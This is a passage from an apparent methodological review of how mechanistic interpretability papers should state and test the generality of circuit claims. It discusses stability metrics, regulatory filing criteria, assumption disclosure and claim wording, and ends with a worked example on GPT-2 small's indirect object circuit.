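| Axis | Form of the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Heads that do X exist in all these models | Every model has a head that copies the remaining name |
| Position | Heads that do X are at a certain depth | The copying heads are in the last third of the layers |
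| Development | Heads that do X appear after a certain amount of training | The copying heads appear within the first 10 billion tokens |
| Relation | Heads that do X have a fixed relation to heads that do Y | Earlier heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name |
| Configuration | Heads that do X occupy a certain region of weight space | The copying heads have similar output weights |

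Trott thinks two circuits must share a function to count as the same, and that this is probably the only axis on which they must agree. Agreement on other axes adds confidence, and disagreement can also be informative, for example if a head appears later in smaller models. Induction heads match well across models in function, development, relation and relative position. Previous-token heads appear at similar times in different models but in less predictable places, so a claim about their timing can replicate even if a claim about their position does not.

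The reliability of a claim of shared function depends on the test for that function. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* recommends that researchers not assign a head a meaningful role until it passes a matched intervention test, even if removing the head damages the behaviour.

The axes specify which property should carry over, but not how precisely. "The middle layers" could mean half of the model or a tenth of it. Trott's example of a relational claim places one kind of head in the layer immediately after another kind. In the three-layer toy model that Musat and colleagues trained, with some seeds there was a layer between the previous-token head and the induction head. "In the next layer" fails for those seeds, but "in a later layer" holds for all of them. Papers therefore need to state both the axis and the precision.

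### Proposals that measure stability

Méloux and colleagues want papers to report how much a circuit's edges and its error vary when researchers resample the prompts. They tentatively consider a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8. They also ask authors to vary the analysis settings and the strength of the intervention, and to disclose if a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

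This proposal measures edges, although Méloux and colleagues recognise that fluctuating edges could hide a stable core. Researchers could repeat the calculation for heads or layers, but the 0.8 standard would then be easier to meet because coarser units overlap more by chance.

Mahale proposes a criterion for evidence that companies might file under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. The filer lists every defensible way of doing the analysis, with a citation for each option, and publishes code that turns a circuit into a claim. If $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that give the most common claim, the evidence is "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ when

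$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. The filer also has to report how many analyses produced no claim and whether pooling different kinds of analysis distorts the result.

On the indirect object task, 41% of analyses made the most common claim about the layer band and circuit size. Even the loosest tolerance Mahale considered requires 80% agreement. The claim that came closest, at 73%, was about which part of the prompt matters most, and it had only two possible answers.

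The criterion is more lenient than it looks. Mahale says an audit means that two auditors reach the same conclusion. But if 80% of analyses agree on one claim, two analyses chosen at random will disagree 32% to 36% of the time, depending on how much the other 20% agree with each other.

It also doesn't correct for chance. Mahale's largest circuits would pass at any tolerance because they all give the same claim, but so would random circuits of the same size. Filers should therefore also report $\pi^*$ for random circuits.

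### Proposals about assumptions and wording

A stable result can still rest on a false assumption. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and to name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list the assumptions, give a test or possible counterexample for each core one, and explain how the conclusions change if that assumption fails. Their central point is that a good faithfulness score does not show that these assumptions hold.

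Some of the assumptions are about the level of detail. Researchers who ablate single neurons assume that the relevant information is concentrated in them. Researchers who study features may assume that an autoencoder has found the model's true units. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. If earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers would have known which conclusions this result called into question.

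Lin and Liu chose ten papers from four areas of interpretability to show that disclosure is rare, and one person coded the papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and also found no such sections. This adds little evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. They also agreed poorly on whether papers had partly disclosed their assumptions (kappa = 0.26).

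Lin and Liu apply their protocol to the indirect object circuit and say that Wang and colleagues never considered the possibility of parallel pathways. That seems too harsh, since Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of claims with their evidence. It distinguishes associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on a particular input if something inside the model had been different. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method allowed.

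AI models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims under human oversight. When 43 of the claims were checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. Seven AI models, including Opus 4.5, then separately classified all the claims using a fixed prompt. They agreed moderately on how strongly the claims were worded, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement), below the target of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. The models found a gap in between 34% and 66% of claims, with Opus 4.5 finding one in 42% this time.

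The result also depends on what ordinary words such as "encodes" mean. Annotators were told to treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, so a paper that trains a simple classifier on activations and says the model "encodes" plurals has the largest possible gap. But Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, which would leave no gap. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate of how often the wording is ambiguous, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

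Their checklist nearly covers the level at which a claim is expected to hold. It has one entry for what the authors varied and another for where the claim applies "and not beyond". Their example specifies a model, a language and a task, but no unit.

Elsewhere, they suggest that the level should depend on how people will use the claim. For example, steering may require only the right subspace, whereas editing knowledge requires individual directions. If so, the reproducible subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found could be enough for some kinds of steering, even though the individual features in them change from run to run.

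*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a "mechanism card" for each explanation. The card states which aspects of the mechanism the evidence settles and which still have several alternatives. It must also describe at least one test that could rule the mechanism out. An author could use it, for instance, to say that the evidence settles which heads matter but not which edges connect them.

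### Shared standards and the choice of unit

Even with good disclosure, papers that use different units are hard to compare. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can describe the same behaviour with a circuit of modules, features or neurons, and that each type of circuit needs its own checks. They call for common evaluation protocols and reporting practices.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results on a shared platform, and that the community turn the lessons into minimal guidelines it can keep revising. Software would trace the assumptions and experiments behind each claim. They are responding to a case where two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly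 because their methods differed.

Lan and colleagues deliberately leave the guidelines to the community, so they set no rule about level. A statement of level would suit their approach, which is modeled partly on the minimum reporting standard that biologists published in 2001 for experiments on gene activity. Reviewers could check such a statement quickly. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) already uses pass-or-fail checklists to assess the coherence, reproducibility and generalizability of interpretability research, including work by AI agents.

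Drawing on neuroscience, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. They propose treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing the neighbouring levels. If one neuron seems to explain a behaviour, researchers should check whether the rest of the population still carries out the computation, and if a pattern across many neurons seems to explain it, whether a few neurons are enough. Researchers would then look for what stays constant across seeds and other conditions, and use the result to reconsider the unit.

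Hu and colleagues do not want their principles to become a fixed checklist, and they accept that several levels may each capture part of a mechanism. They describe how to choose a level, but not what authors should report about it. Stating a level is compatible with their view if authors present it as their current hypothesis.

| Proposal | Does it address the level of a claim? |
|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | No, it measures stability at the level of edges |
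| Mahale | Partly, it tests three levels of detail but does not ask authors to justify one |
| Lin and Liu | Indirectly, because some of the assumptions concern the unit |
| Joshi and colleagues | Partly, it asks where a claim applies and relates the unit to its use |
| Lan and colleagues | No, though the community could add such a rule |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes, as a research procedure without a reporting rule |

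### Objections

A company that monitors one deployed model may not care whether a retrained copy would have the same heads. Trott accepts that generalisation doesn't matter for a purely idiographic claim, meaning one about a single model. Such a claim doesn't need to be tested on retrained models, but it should still hold for new prompts and under other reasonable analyses. All the disagreement in Mahale's study arose within a single model. The claim must also specify the model version, because further training can change what a head does, as it did for head 4.6 in Pythia-160M.

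A related objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in each new model, so nobody will need to generalise. Such tools would help only if they produced consistent results. Trott adds that researchers would still need a vocabulary for comparing those results.

Cost is a stronger objection, since labs can't be expected to train a frontier model ten times to check a circuit. But authors can state the level at which they expect a claim to hold without testing it, and it is useful to report that a claim was not tested across training seeds. They can also test the same kind of claim on families of small models with public training runs, such as Pythia. Trott cautions that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, so success in small models does not establish the claim for a frontier model.

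Even within a model family, a claim that holds in every one of a few training runs may still fail often in others. If it holds in all five retrained models, the data are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. With ten models, the limit is 26%. Papers should therefore give the number of separately trained models instead of saying only that a result holds "across seeds".

Any threshold for replication is partly arbitrary, and sometimes the choice matters a great deal. In the study by Méloux and colleagues, circuits had an average index of 0.79 across new datasets and 0.80 across paraphrased prompts, so both results would pass a threshold of 0.75 and neither would pass one of 0.85. Mahale's main result is far below every threshold considered. Most research papers can avoid the problem by reporting the agreement next to the chance level and letting readers judge. A regulator,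 however, needs a threshold because it has to accept or reject a filing, and that threshold should depend on the harm a wrong explanation could do.

The most serious worry is that authors would make their claims too vague to fail. For example, "some attention heads matter for this task" would pass almost any test but help hardly anyone. Comparing the claim against random circuits would expose part of the problem, because a claim deserves little credit if random circuits support it equally well. Authors could also report the finest level at which the claim held and the next finer level at which it failed. Readers would then know whether a claim is coarse because the evidence supported nothing finer or because the authors didn't look further.

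Predictions help too. Biderman and colleagues argue that interpretability research too often describes a trained model when it should predict what researchers will find. Before examining a new set of models, an author could publish the level at which a claim is expected to hold and an observation that would contradict it. All of these measures require attentive reviewers. Lin and Liu expect some authors to fill disclosure sections with boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

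### A worked statement for the indirect object circuit

A good statement would distinguish claims about the GPT-2 small that OpenAI released from claims about retrained copies. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) provides evidence on both. It uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for which name appears twice, and looks for attention heads that are enough to switch the model's answer.

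In the released model, 11 of the 14 heads with the largest effects belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues published, compared with about 2.5 expected by chance. The original name mover 9.6 is not among the 14. The smallest set that reaches a cut-off of 0.9 consists of three of the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers. This makes sense because the paired prompts differ only in which name is repeated, and these heads carry that information.

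The paper also examines five GPT-2 small models that Stanford researchers trained with different seeds. In each, two or three heads are enough to meet a stricter cut-off of 0.95. OpenAI's model needs four, at least when the search is limited to its 14 leading heads. That difference may not come from the seed, because the Stanford models were also trained on different data from OpenAI's.

The table combines these results with those from earlier studies. The last column shows whether a careful author should include each finding in the claim.

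| Unit and model | What varied | Agreement | Chance level | Include? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, released model | Method of finding heads | 11 of 14 in the published circuit | 2.5 of 14 | Yes |
| Edges, released model | New datasets, same method | Jaccard index of 0.88 | Below 0.01 | Only for that method |
| Edges, released model | Seven analysis choices | Jaccard index of 0.14 | About 0.02 | No |
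| Dominant layer band, released model | The same seven choices, at fixed circuit size | 73% of pairs | 62% of pairs | No |
| A small set of heads, retrained models | Training seed | Two or three heads in five of five models | Needs a test of random heads | Yes |
| Algorithm, Pythia models | Model size and stage of training | Expected heads generally supply over half the effect | Needs a test of random heads | Provisionally |

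The chance level for edge overlap is 0.02 when averaged over the actual mix of circuit sizes. Mahale's figure of 0.003 is lower because it applies to two circuits of the median size, 200 edges. More than a quarter of Mahale's circuits have 10,000 edges, and large random circuits overlap more. The observed overlap is about six times the averaged chance level, compared with 45 times Mahale's figure, and is still too low to support a claim about particular edges.

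The statement also has to say which prompts it covers. "Find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other" gives no clear answer if both names appear twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the circuit on variants that repeat the other name too, and an author who has not run such a test should exclude them. With that limit, the paper could print the following:

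In OpenAI's released GPT-2 small, heads 9.9 and 10.0 copy the name that appears once, and heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 steer them away from the name that appears twice. A second method placed all six among its top 14 heads, 11 of which belong to the published circuit (2.5 expected by chance). This claim covers prompts that repeat exactly one of two names. It does not cover individual edges, which change with the method, or a single dominant band of layers. A sound method that found mostly different heads would count against it. A separate claim is that in retrained copies of GPT-2 small, a few attention heads are enough to switch the answer from one name to the other. This held in all five models tested, which differed only in training seed, but random sets of two or three heads still need testing for comparison. The claim does not specify the number of heads, their indices or their layers,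 or assume that they have the same roles as in the released model. A retrained copy that needed dozens of heads would contradict it.
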